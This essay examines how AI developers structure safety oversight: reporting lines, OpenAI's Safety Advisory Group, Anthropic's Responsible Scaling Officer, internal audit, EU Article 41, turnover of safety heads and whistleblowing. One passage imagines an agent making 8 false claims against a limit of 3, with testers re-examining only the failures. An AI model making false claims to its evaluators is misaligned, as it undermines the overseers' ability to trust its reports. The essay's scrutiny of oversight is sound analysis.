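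The credit bureau Equifax shows what can go wrong when security is independent of IT but remote from it. After an earlier security chief and the CIO fell out, the company had its security chief report to the chief legal officer instead of the CIO. This kept the CIO from overruling the security chief, but it left the security chief unable to get the CIO's staff to install a patch. In March 2017 the security team circulated a warning about a flaw in a common piece of web software. The IT staff failed to patch one of the company's public websites, and intruders used the flaw to take data on about 148 million people. A committee of the House of Representatives concluded in 2018 that the split between security and IT had contributed to the failure.

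The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) makes a similar case for spreading risk specialists across engineering teams. A central risk team can become a place where people file warnings without acting on them, which is why many security organisations have moved their specialists closer to the engineers.

The case against the merger is that research executives now oversee the assessment of their own work. Glaese is also head of alignment, so the same person is responsible for training a model to behave and for the evidence on whether it does. Given the agent's 8 false claims against a limit of 3, a research executive with a launch date might ask the testers whether all the prompts were realistic. The testers drop the unrealistic ones, run the test again and get 4. Someone then says that two of those four cases were ambiguous. Each step may be defensible,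 but nobody would have reviewed the prompts if the model had passed. An assessor outside research is more likely to ask why only the failures are rechecked.

Chen's point about speed also supports the case for independent review. aidatumpoint recommends a careful reading of the memo's sentence about faster training and shorter release cycles. Shorter cycles put more pressure on the people who run research, which makes a reviewer whose success doesn't depend on the schedule more useful. The Next Web adds that when a named team decides whether a model has crossed a critical threshold, regulators and staff know whom to hold accountable for that decision. OpenAI's reply that the specialists all report to Saachi Jain partly answers this, since it names a person, but Jain reports to Glaese.

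The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in September suggests that the merged structure didn't stop bad news from reaching the top. But it's weak evidence of independence, since Altman had his own reasons to agree. Jain had also started as interim head while OpenAI looked for a permanent one. An interim head is easy to remove because the company can appoint someone else.

The argument for the merger is mostly about involving the staff who make a model safe early on, while the argument against it is mostly about the independence of whoever judges whether they have succeeded. A developer can put its alignment engineers and most of its testers in research and still have someone outside research make the final judgment. Microsoft did roughly this when it left the final review to its central security team. OpenAI's merger would be much less of a concern if the Safety Advisory Group were independent of the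 executives who run research.

### The Safety Advisory Group and the Responsible Scaling Officer

The published rules answer few of the five questions, either for OpenAI's group or for Anthropic's officer.

| | Safety Advisory Group (OpenAI) | Responsible Scaling Officer (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Chief executive or a delegate, for one year at a time | Not specified |
| Who pays | Not specified | Not specified |
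| Who assesses | Not specified | Not specified |
| Who can remove | Not specified, but the chief executive or a delegate can decline to reappoint | Not specified |
| Access to the board alone | No stated right | No stated right |

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate appoints the group's members and chair. The stated purpose of one-year terms is to mix continuity with fresh perspectives. That is reasonable for a panel of experts, but it works poorly for people who may have to oppose the person appointing them. A member who recommends against a launch in March needs the same executive's goodwill to be reappointed the following year. Lawmakers who want officials to be independent tend to give them long, non-renewable terms, such as the eight years served by members of the European Central Bank's executive board.

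The members also hold leadership jobs at OpenAI, and presumably have managers who assess them in those jobs. A member who works in research ultimately reports to Chen. The group's mixed membership offers some protection, because a research executive has less power over members from other departments. But all the members ultimately report to the chief executive, who also decides what resources the framework gets.

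The group has no stated right to meet privately with the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee can demand reports and information, but under the Preparedness Framework these come from the company's leadership. Even when a risk develops suddenly, the group's chair is instructed to coordinate with leadership. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 still referred readers to these rules, although the company has since said it will revise the Preparedness Framework.

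A private session each quarter between the advisory group's chair and the committee would be worthwhile and would cost OpenAI almost nothing. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and Zico Kolter still chairs it. In September 2026 the foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and has since worked on testing advanced models for the US government. Directors with that background could follow an argument about whether a test's prompts were realistic, if someone told them about it.

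Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more authority than OpenAI's group, but the governance section of the Responsible Scaling Policy has no rules on how the officer is appointed, paid, assessed or removed. The officer's independence therefore depends heavily on who holds the post. Jared Kaplan still appears to hold it. NeuronFeed's undated profile, *Jared Kaplan*, lists him in the post, although the policy's governance section doesn't name the officer.

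As a co-founder, Kaplan would be hard for a chief executive to push out. Kaplan's departure would alarm staff and investors, while a hired safety manager's might not, and Kaplan could presumably contact any director regardless of the policy. The next officer might have neither advantage. Kaplan also has a founder's financial interest in the company's success, which a long delay could harm.

A bigger problem is that Kaplan is also chief science officer. A CISO who reports to the CIO judges a manager's work, but Kaplan partly judges his own, as did his predecessor, Sam McCandlish. Kaplan may well be scrupulous about this, but auditors have to avoid this kind of conflict.

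Anthropic recognises such conflicts when it chooses outside reviewers for its risk reports. They must not have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there, requirements that Kaplan would fail, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the choice. The officer's job is different because it requires inside knowledge, but there isn't always an outside review to compensate for the officer's conflicts. Anthropic must obtain a full review only when a report covers highly capable models and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk, although the Trust can also ask for one.

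The chief executive and the officer jointly send the board and the Trust each approved risk report, along with the internal criticism of it. This works well when the officer agrees with the chief executive, but if the officer had given way under pressure, the board and the Trust would probably not learn of it from a joint letter.

The policy protects the officer's role better than it protects the person who holds it. The board must consult the Trust before approving any change to the policy, so the chief executive can't abolish the role alone. OpenAI's head of preparedness seems to have had less protection. Dylan Scandinaro joined from Anthropic in February 2026 to run that team and by August had moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI, according to The Next Web. OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team, and Scandinaro may have wanted the new job. Still, executives who can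 change a safety leader's job can move that person out of the role without dismissing them.

### Internal audit

The three lines model is a standard way for banks and other large companies to separate the people who manage a risk from the people who check them. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, published the current version in 2020. The first line is the staff who make and sell the product and manage the risks it creates. The second line is specialists, such as risk managers and compliance officers, who set standards for those staff and challenge their decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing what the board thinks they are.

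In a bank, a loan officer lends the money, a credit risk manager limits how much the officer can lend to one borrower, and an auditor checks a sample of loans to see whether anyone followed the limits. These roles are called the three lines of defense. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, worked out how AI companies could use this structure. At OpenAI, the researchers who train a model would be in the first line, and the preparedness staff and the Safety Advisory Group would be in the second.

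Many CISOs work in both the first and second lines of defense, because they run the firewalls and also write the security rules. Heads of safety often do both kinds of work too. An alignment team does so when it trains a model and also reports on the model's honesty, which is one way to describe what worries critics of OpenAI's merger.

Internal audit does much better on the five questions. Under the profession's standards, the board decides the chief auditor's appointment, removal and pay, and meets the auditor without management present. The auditor may still report to the chief executive on everyday matters such as expenses and office space. In return, auditors stay out of decisions, because an auditor who helped to approve a launch couldn't credibly review that approval a year later.

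In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett argues that internal audit could find risk management practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the company's risks than the executives provide, and serve as a point of contact for whistleblowers. More broadly, Schuett argues that AI developers shouldn't invent their own forms of risk governance while ignoring those that other industries already use.

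An auditor at an AI developer might check the last ten launches to see whether the test results reached the reviewers before the decision, how often testers had to repeat a failed test, and whether the company ever fixed the problems it had put off until the next version. These checks don't require the auditor to know more about biology or hacking than the preparedness staff do. They would also be a good way to catch the habit of re-examining only the failures.

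AI Productivity reports that Anthropic acknowledged that, in the first year under its scaling policy, some evaluations ran three days late and documentation procedures were unclear. The company judged the effect on safety to be minimal. It may have been right, but that judgement would be more convincing from someone who didn't run the evaluations. Anthropic now commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it has followed the policy's main procedures, but the review doesn't examine whether the company's decisions were good.

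The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, follows the three lines model fairly closely. A developer can satisfy the code's section on responsibilities by, among other things, assigning the monitoring of risk management to an executive who doesn't also run research or product development, and assurance to someone else, with support from internal audit or an equivalent. As vice-president of research and safety, Glaese wouldn't qualify as the monitoring executive, so OpenAI would need someone else in that role to comply this way.

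Schuett concedes in the 2022 article that there is little empirical evidence that the three lines model works, even though many industries treat it as best practice. Banks had versions of it before the 2008 financial crisis, and many still failed. In the 2023 article, he calls internal audit an obvious first step that might not be enough.

Audits have other limits. Few people know both how to audit a company and how to judge a test of a model. Auditors can report that a company followed its procedures even when those procedures are inadequate, and a clean report may reassure directors who should be worried. An audit also tends to come after the decision, which is little help if the launch has already caused serious harm.

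OpenAI may have to set up an internal audit function anyway, because it is preparing to sell shares to the public and the New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have one. Its auditors would probably spend their time on the accounts unless the board told them to cover model safety as well.

### The protected head of compliance under Article 41

EU law already protects the independence of a role similar to head of trust and safety. The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess whether their services create risks such as spreading illegal content, distorting elections or harming children, and act on what they find. Article 41 requires each company to have a compliance function that is independent of its operations and has enough authority, standing and resources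 to monitor whether the company obeys the act.

The head of that function must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to the company's management body, usually its board of directors, and may warn that body about risks. The company can't remove the head without that body's prior approval. The company must also give the head's name and contact details to the European Commission and the national regulator, so a sudden replacement would be hard to hide.

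Article 41 therefore settles removal and access to the board, the two questions on which the rules at OpenAI and Anthropic are weakest. It requires the management body to ensure that the head is qualified and independent, but it doesn't specify who appoints the head or sets their pay. On pay, AI developers could copy EU banking law, which requires banks to pay control staff for meeting the objectives of their own function, regardless of how well the businesses they oversee perform. Under such a rule, a delayed launch would not reduce the head of safety's pay.

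The protected head can't stop a launch, so a platform could introduce a feature over the head's objections as long as it met its other duties under the act. Anthropic's officer, by contrast, has to approve decisions but has no stated protection against removal. Outsiders also can't easily tell how well Article 41 works, because nobody hears about the dismissals it prevents.

The phrase "management body" leaves a loophole. Article 41 closely follows the wording of an older rule for heads of risk management at banks, but the banking rule requires approval from the management body "in its supervisory function", meaning the directors in their role of overseeing the executives. Article 41 omits those words. Many large platforms serve Europe through Irish subsidiaries, and a parent company can fill a subsidiary's board with its own executives, who could then approve the removal of the person who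 was supposed to check them.

An AI developer that copied Article 41 would face the same difficulty. OpenAI has made the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for overseeing severe risks under European rules, so that board would be the natural one to protect a European head of safety. The banking version would be safer. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee, which Altman left in 2024, could give the approval. At Anthropic, the directors elected by the Long-Term Benefit Trust could give it.

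## Turnover, dismissal and resignation in protest

A rule that the board must approve the removal of a head of safety helps only if executives would otherwise remove people. News reports make it hard to tell whether they do, because reporters call almost any change of job a departure. The word can mean that a head of safety was reassigned, was dismissed, moved to a rival, resigned for ordinary reasons such as family or tiredness, or resigned in protest at what the company was doing. The remedy depends on which of these happened. A company that loses people to rivals can raise their pay, but more pay won't help if executives keep moving them to other jobs.

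### Evidence for each kind of exit

When a company reassigns someone rather than dismissing them, it is usually unclear whether they wanted the move. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Madry, its first head of preparedness, to research on how models reason. Altman called the new project very important, according to Reuters (2024), and the company told staff that Madry would have a "bigger role". Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*, thought the new job looked much less prominent than the old one. Less than a week after the move, a group of senators sent Altman a letter with questions about safety, according to CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. The letter is therefore unlikely to have caused the move, unless OpenAI knew it was coming. Knowing who proposed the move would be more useful than knowing its timing.

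The two sides in a dismissal often give different reasons for it. CNN (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in February that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a senior safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her firing had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. She called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false". Her opposition to the product doesn't prove that OpenAI fired her for it, since someone can oppose a product and also mistreat a colleague. Better evidence would be when the complaint arrived, who investigated it, and how OpenAI had treated similar complaints against people who hadn't raised objections.

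A friendly farewell is weak evidence of why someone left. Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of Elon Musk's company xAI who led its research and safety work, left in February 2026. He thanked Musk and promised to stay close as a friend of the team, according to Fortune (2026), but Tech Brew (2026) reported that Musk made it sound as though he had pushed Ba and another co-founder out. Silence is weak evidence too, because departing staff may have signed agreements not to criticise the company, as OpenAI used to have them do.

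The best evidence that someone resigned in protest is that they cited the company's conduct as their reason when they left, at some personal sacrifice. Jan Leike's exit from OpenAI in May 2024 fits well. Leike, who had led alignment, wrote that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic, a rival, less than two weeks later. The new job reduced his sacrifice, but his complaint about computing power was specific enough for OpenAI to rebut with figures if it was wrong.

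Mrinank Sharma's exit is harder to classify. Sharma led safeguards research at Anthropic and resigned on 9 February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". The letter gave no specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, but Sharma wrote of having seen how hard it was to let "our values govern our actions". That reads like a criticism of Anthropic, although it is unclear which action Sharma meant. Many headlines called the resignation a protest, but the letter doesn't establish that it was one.

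### Departures since 2023

The table lists heads of safety, and a few people who led narrower safety work, who left or changed post.

| Date | Person and post | What happened | Stated reason | Who took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Dave Willner, trust and safety, OpenAI | Ordinary resignation | Time with young family | Mira Murati, temporarily |
| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, co-lead of Superalignment, OpenAI | Ordinary resignation | A personal project | John Schulman |
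| May 2024 | Jan Leike, co-lead of Superalignment, OpenAI | Protest, then a move to Anthropic | Company priorities, lack of computing power | John Schulman |
| July 2024 | Aleksander Madry, preparedness, OpenAI | Reassignment | An important research project | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng |
| August 2024 | John Schulman, alignment science, OpenAI | Move to Anthropic | More hands-on alignment research | Unclear |
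| October 2024 | Sam McCandlish, Responsible Scaling Officer, Anthropic | Reassignment | Unclear | Jared Kaplan |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage, AGI readiness, OpenAI | Resignation with some criticism | Limits on publishing | Other teams |
| November 2024 | Lilian Weng, safety systems, OpenAI | Ordinary resignation, later a start-up | Wish to try something new | Johannes Heidecke |
| March 2025 | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, preparedness, OpenAI | Reassignment, apparently by choice | Return to hands-on building | Nobody until February 2026 |
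| Early 2026 | Ryan Beiermeister, product policy, OpenAI | Dismissal | Discrimination, which she denies | Unclear |
| February 2026 | Mrinank Sharma, safeguards research, Anthropic | Resignation, perhaps in protest | Values and actions | Unclear |
| February 2026 | Jimmy Ba, research and safety, xAI | Resignation or dismissal | Disputed | Unclear |
| February 2026 | Joshua Achiam, mission alignment, OpenAI | Reassignment | New post as "chief futurist" | Nobody |
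| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke, safety systems, OpenAI | Resignation after a reorganisation | Unclear | Saachi Jain |
| By August 2026 | Dylan Scandinaro, preparedness, OpenAI | Reassignment | Work on self-improving AI | Specialists under Jain |
| August 2026 | Chloé Bakalar, ethics, OpenAI | Resignation | Unclear | Unclear |
| October 2026 | David Robinson, formerly safety transparency, OpenAI | Protest | Too little care between launches | Unclear |

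Only two of the 17 are clear protests, and five are reassignments. The press covers the protests most, probably because people who are reassigned rarely publish essays about the move. Candela's move became public about three weeks later, when he announced on LinkedIn that he was now an "intern" on a healthcare team, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

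Fourteen of the 17 worked at OpenAI. This may reflect real instability, but OpenAI has also had more safety posts with public titles and more reporters watching them. None of the 17 worked at Google DeepMind. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reported that DeepMind lost two famous researchers within a week in June 2026, Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper to Anthropic, but they were known for language models and protein structure prediction rather than safety. A head of safety could change jobs inside Google and few people outside would notice.

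### The teams OpenAI dissolved

OpenAI has also dissolved three teams whose leaders are in the table. It announced the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, in July 2023 to work out within four years how to align AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI planned to give the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by June 2023, but Fortune later reported that the team had never received it. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, when both leaders left. In October 2024 it broke up Brundage's group, which had advised on whether the company and the world were ready for highly capable AI.

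The third was the mission alignment team, whose seven members moved to other teams in early 2026. Accounts of its purpose differ. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes a group set up in 2024 to promote the company's mission of making AI benefit everyone. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes a much more technical-sounding OpenAI description, about keeping systems safe, trustworthy and aligned with human values. If Platformer is right, losing the team mattered less for the safety of any particular model.

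Most of the staff in these teams seem to have kept their jobs. But when a team is dissolved, the company loses a manager who can ask for people and computing power for that team's work. After Superalignment was dissolved, nobody in particular had a reason to press for the missing 20% of computing power.

OpenAI denies that it disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but the team may have gone through a similar change before. In April 2025, after Candela's move, a spokesperson told Obsolete that preparedness work was now spread across several teams, with governance under the Safety Advisory Group. Eight months later OpenAI was advertising for a head of preparedness again. By August 2026 separate leaders were again responsible for separate risks, and Scandinaro's exit from the post appeared to be the only change, according to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team*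 (2026). The current arrangement may not be permanent, but a post that exists only intermittently can't build up much authority.

### How long heads of preparedness last

OpenAI announced Madry's appointment in October 2023 (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI creates new team to assess AI risks*, 2023). He gave the Senate a statement as head of preparedness on 6 December, before OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework later that month. Obsolete gives December as the team's start date. Madry held the post for nearly nine months. Candela held it for about eight, at first jointly with Weng, while a researcher, Tejal Patwardhan, managed much of the daily work.

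Nobody then held the post of head of preparedness for about ten months. *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary* (Rogelberg, 2025) named Madry as the previous head and didn't mention Candela, which suggests that Candela's time in the post had attracted little notice. Altman called Scandinaro "by far the best candidate", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Scandinaro left the post after five or six months.

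These three completed tenures averaged about seven and a half months. If nobody has replaced Scandinaro, the post has also been empty for about 15 of its 37 months. Head of safety systems has been a steadier job. Heidecke took it over when Weng left in November 2024, according to PYMNTS, and kept it for about 20 months.

The most quoted figure for CISO tenure is 26 months, from a 2020 survey of British and American security chiefs by Nominet, the company that runs the .uk internet domain. Other estimates range from about 18 months to more than four years, partly because some surveys measure how long serving CISOs have been in post and others measure how long former CISOs stayed.

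The average completed tenure differs from the average time served so far. Suppose half of all CISOs last one year and half last five. The average completed tenure is three years. But a survey on a random day is five times as likely to include someone in a five-year tenure as someone in a one-year tenure, because the longer tenure covers five times as many days. On average, respondents are halfway through their tenures. The average time served so far is therefore one-sixth of half a year plus five-sixths of two and a half years, or about 2.2 years.

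When the number of posts is steady, the average time served so far equals the average of the squared tenures divided by twice the average tenure. This is half the average completed tenure if everyone stays equally long, but it can be longer than the average completed tenure if a few people stay for decades and most leave quickly. It is lower in a young profession, where many holders have only just started.

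A survey of current heads of safety would include Kaplan, who has been Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer for about two years, and Jain, who took over safety systems in July. It would miss the preparedness post if that post is vacant. A table of departures, by contrast, leaves out anyone who stays.

Three completed tenures at one company can't support much of a conclusion. If a head of preparedness were equally likely to leave in any month, the 95% confidence interval for the average tenure would run from three months to three years. That range includes Nominet's figure for CISOs. One successor who stayed for three years would nearly double the observed average. The cases also aren't independent, since the same chief executive ran the company throughout.

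### Power, pay or direction

Security managers often say that CISOs leave because companies hold them accountable for risks they have no power to reduce. Leike's complaint about computing power supports the same explanation for heads of safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned from OpenAI earlier in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that the company was increasingly marginalising people who worked mainly on safety and preparedness. Kaplan's longer service is also consistent with this explanation, because Anthropic's officer must approve decisions and Kaplan is a founder.

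But Sutskever left OpenAI even though he had power there as a co-founder and chief scientist. Madry's case also fits this explanation poorly. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Madry was at one point the only person in a safety role there with any real power. If so, OpenAI moved the head of safety who had the most power. An executive might reassign a powerful reviewer more readily than a powerless one, who causes little trouble.

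Competition for researchers explains other exits better. Few people can run this work, and rival companies want the same ones. Schulman went to Anthropic and, about six months later, to Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up that Weng also joined. By January 2026 that company was losing researchers to OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). Many people with no safety role have left their companies too. Six of xAI's 12 founders had left by February 2026, and in 2024 Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, and two of its senior researchers announced their departures on the same day. Safety turnover therefore needs to be compared with turnover among other senior staff.

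OpenAI's safety committee of May 2024 allows a very small comparison of this kind. Three of its five technical members led safety work, and all three had left those posts by late November. Obsolete found in April 2025 that the other two, the head of security and the chief scientist, were still in the same or similar jobs. If three of the five had left at random, there would be a one in ten chance that they were the three safety leaders. That is suggestive, but convincing evidence would require similar results from several more committees.

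Competition for researchers within a company may also contribute to turnover. OpenAI moved Madry to reasoning research shortly before it released its first model trained to reason at length. A company short of excellent researchers can reassign its head of safety, and the safety team then loses its leader as it would if a rival had hired them. Higher pay for the safety post wouldn't prevent this, but requiring board approval for the move might.

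Some people leave because they disagree with the company's direction, and more authority over launches might not have kept them. Brundage wrote on leaving that no leading developer was ready for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. He also wanted more freedom to publish. The founders of Anthropic had left OpenAI in 2020 partly because they thought it was putting commerce before safety. Disagreement is hard to separate from lack of power as a reason for leaving, because someone who loses an argument about direction will usually feel powerless. One test is to ask what concession would have made the person stay. Enough computing power might have kept Leike for a while, but it's hard to think of a concession that would satisfy someone who believes nobody should be building the technology yet.

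A simpler answer for the preparedness post, judging by the table, is that OpenAI seems to have treated it as a temporary assignment. None of its three holders left by resigning from the company. Candela apparently chose to move and Scandinaro may have, but OpenAI let or made each of the three take another job, and once it left the post empty for most of a year. Few banks would treat the CISO's post this way, because their regulator would ask who was doing the job.

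### Twitter in November 2022

At Twitter, the CISO and the head of trust and safety left within about a day of each other. Elon Musk bought the company on 27 October 2022 and laid off about half its staff a week later. On 9 November Twitter began selling its blue check mark, which had shown that an account was genuine, to anyone who paid $8 a month. The trust and safety team, under Yoel Roth, had warned in writing that impostors would buy it.

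Twitter was also under an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency. Six months earlier the company had paid $150 million for targeting advertising with phone numbers that people had given for security. The order required it to review the privacy and security risks of new products before launch. Lea Kissner, the CISO, had responsibilities under the order, as did the chief privacy officer and the chief compliance officer. All three had resigned by 10 November, and Roth resigned that day too. According to press reports, a company lawyer told colleagues that engineers would now have to certify for themselves that their work complied.

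Kissner's public message called leaving a hard decision but gave no reason. Eight days later, Roth argued in the New York Times that a company whose owner sets policy by edict has little need for a trust and safety department. By their own accounts, only Roth resigned in protest. But three officers who shared a legal duty left together, so it's reasonable to suspect they shared a reason. The owner's launch schedule left almost no time for the reviews they were responsible for.

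The resignations did get the FTC's attention. It said on 10 November that it was following events at Twitter "with deep concern" and later questioned several former employees under oath. Twitter suspended sales of the check mark on 11 November, though probably more because of impostors than because of the resignations. One impostor had posed as the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free. Twitter brought the product back in December with more safeguards.

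That December Musk told employees to give outside writers full access to the company's internal systems. Longtime security employees who had stayed arranged for Twitter staff to look things up for the writers instead, and the FTC's chair told Congress in 2024 that this had protected users' private information. If those employees had resigned with Kissner in November, there might have been nobody left to make that arrangement. A head of safety who is thinking of resigning should consider who would handle the next bad instruction if they left.

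### When a resignation changes anything

Outsiders learn something from a resignation in protest because the person gives up salary, perhaps shares, and any influence over the next decision. The company can still ignore the resignation unless someone with power over the company is paying attention. At Twitter, a regulator already had an order in force, but Leike had no comparable audience when he left OpenAI. Eleven days after he published his criticisms, OpenAI's board announced its Safety and Security Committee, and the timing suggests that the departures contributed. However, the committee's first members included Altman, whose priorities Leike had criticised.

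A resignation in protest probably has more effect when colleagues who stay support it. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the risk of human extinction, key members of staff publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Anthropic could lose one researcher without much difficulty, but it still had to work with the others. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention in the following days, which the heads of AI companies increased by calling for a slowdown. Coxon's resignation doesn't fully explain the slower pace that followed, because OpenAI had announced its own slowdown a month earlier. Coxon also wasn't a head of safety,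 so seniority may matter less than timing and support.

A specific demand is easier to meet than a general one, and easier for outsiders to check. David Robinson, who had written the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, argued in an essay for The Atlantic in October 2026 that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough". He blamed OpenAI's culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes his view that the company "has thrived by trial and error". Robinson may well be right, and he would know how rushed the reports were. But OpenAI could answer that it keeps strengthening its safety practices, and outsiders can't check whether its culture has improved. If he had demanded a minimum number of weeks between the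 final tests and a launch, anyone could have checked whether OpenAI complied.

A resignation may just remove a critic. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, so it stops hearing their complaints. OpenAI folded Brundage's team into other departments, and after that it had no senior adviser whose main job was to ask whether it was ready. Each such exit also makes the next dispute easier for executives to win, because fewer people are left to object.

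Disclosure rules can make a resignation more useful. When a listed American company changes its auditor, it must disclose any recent serious disagreements between them, and the auditor writes a letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. If a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company operates, the company must describe the disagreement publicly. These rules don't cover a CISO or a head of safety. An AI developer could voluntarily apply the auditor rule to its head of safety, with some details kept confidential, and have its board interview anyone leaving that role without executives present. These measures should also cover reassignments, because a rule limited to resignations would have missed Madry and Candela, who never left OpenAI.

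## Whistleblowing by the people in charge of safety

A head of safety who loses an argument about a launch can accept the decision, resign, or take the evidence to someone with the power to act on it, such as a regulator or an independent director. The last option is whistleblowing, in which an insider alerts a person or organization that can investigate or correct suspected lawbreaking or serious danger.

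In internal escalation, an employee takes a disagreement up the management chain as an ordinary part of the job. Public dissent is open criticism of the company. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes David Robinson's essay in The Atlantic as a call to run AI labs like nuclear plants. The essay was dissent because it put an argument to the public rather than evidence to an authority. A leaker secretly gives confidential material to someone with no official duty to deal with it, usually a journalist.

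Reporters use the word more loosely. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) applies it to an Anthropic insider who warned that AI could kill everyone by 2030. The distinctions matter because an American employer can often dismiss someone for dissent or a leak, but not for a report that the law protects. The legal category is wider than everyday usage in one respect, because many statutes protect a report to one's own manager, so the same memo can be both escalation and whistleblowing.

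A head of safety has an awkward place in any reporting system. Suppose a tester tells the head of safety that a colleague tried only easy prompts on a misuse filter, and the head has already approved a launch based on that test. An honest investigation would call that approval into question. If the head later takes the matter to a regulator, the company can reply that the head approved the launch.

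It can also be hard to say when a head of safety is blowing the whistle, because giving warnings is part of the job. Some American courts have denied protection to managers who raised a complaint as part of their normal duties. California's general whistleblower law, however, protects a report whether or not making it is part of the employee's job. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of what it collects in large cases. But it generally won't pay directors, officers or compliance staff for information that reached them through the company's own reporting system, unless, for example, they reported it internally and then waited 120 days. Without that rule, a compliance officer could profit by keeping a complaint from the board and taking it to the government instead.

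### Peiter Zatko and Attaullah Baig

In late 2020, Twitter hired Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker who goes by Mudge, to run its security, a few months after intruders hijacked the accounts of politicians and celebrities. It fired him in January 2022. Zatko said that executives had given a board committee misleading documents about security in December 2021, and that he was preparing a correction. Twitter said he had performed poorly.

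In July 2022 Zatko sent disclosures to the SEC, the FTC and the Justice Department, and newspapers published them in August. He alleged that about half of Twitter's employees had access to live systems holding user data, and that the company had never complied with a 2011 FTC order on security. Parag Agrawal, the chief executive, told staff that Zatko had been accountable for much of the work he was now criticising, a response that almost any security chief who goes to a regulator can expect.

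Attaullah Baig, who describes himself as WhatsApp's former head of security, sued its owner, Meta, in September 2025. He alleged that about 1,500 engineers could copy user data without leaving a trace, and that WhatsApp had failed to deal with the hijacking of more than 100,000 accounts a day. He said he had raised these problems with executives, including Mark Zuckerberg, and had reported them to the SEC before Meta fired him in February 2025. Meta said it dismissed him for poor performance.

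Zatko and Baig both relied on laws about fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the energy company Enron collapsed, protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders or breaches of SEC rules. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 protects people who report securities violations to the SEC, and it created the rewards for doing so. Zatko could argue that Twitter had misled investors and the FTC about its security. Baig sued under Sarbanes-Oxley, arguing that WhatsApp's failings breached a privacy order that the FTC had imposed on the company and that shareholders had a right to know about them.

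The results were mixed. Twitter reportedly paid Zatko about $7 million in June 2022 to settle a dispute over lost pay, under a confidentiality agreement that still let him talk to regulators and Congress. He testified to the Senate that September and later worked on security for the US government. Elon Musk cited the disclosures when he tried to back out of buying Twitter, but he later completed the purchase. Neither the SEC nor the FTC appears to have penalised the company over Zatko's specific claims. Baig first had to complain to the Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which, according to Meta, found no retaliation. Sarbanes-Oxley let him bring the case afresh in federal court because the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days.

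These laws suit security chiefs fairly well, because companies make promises about security to customers, investors and regulators, and a serious weakness often means one of those promises was false. But they fit many AI hazards poorly. Sarbanes-Oxley mostly excludes companies that haven't sold securities to the public, and OpenAI is only now preparing to do so. More importantly, a developer can launch a dangerous model without deceiving anyone. If it warns in its prospectus that the product might help someone make a weapon, shareholders have little basis for complaint, and a head of safety who reports the danger can't show that it involves fraud.

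### From exit agreements to the right to warn

Until May 2024, OpenAI made whistleblowing harder by asking departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million by refusing, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The San Francisco Public Press reports that William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate hearing that signatories weren't allowed to reveal the agreement's existence.

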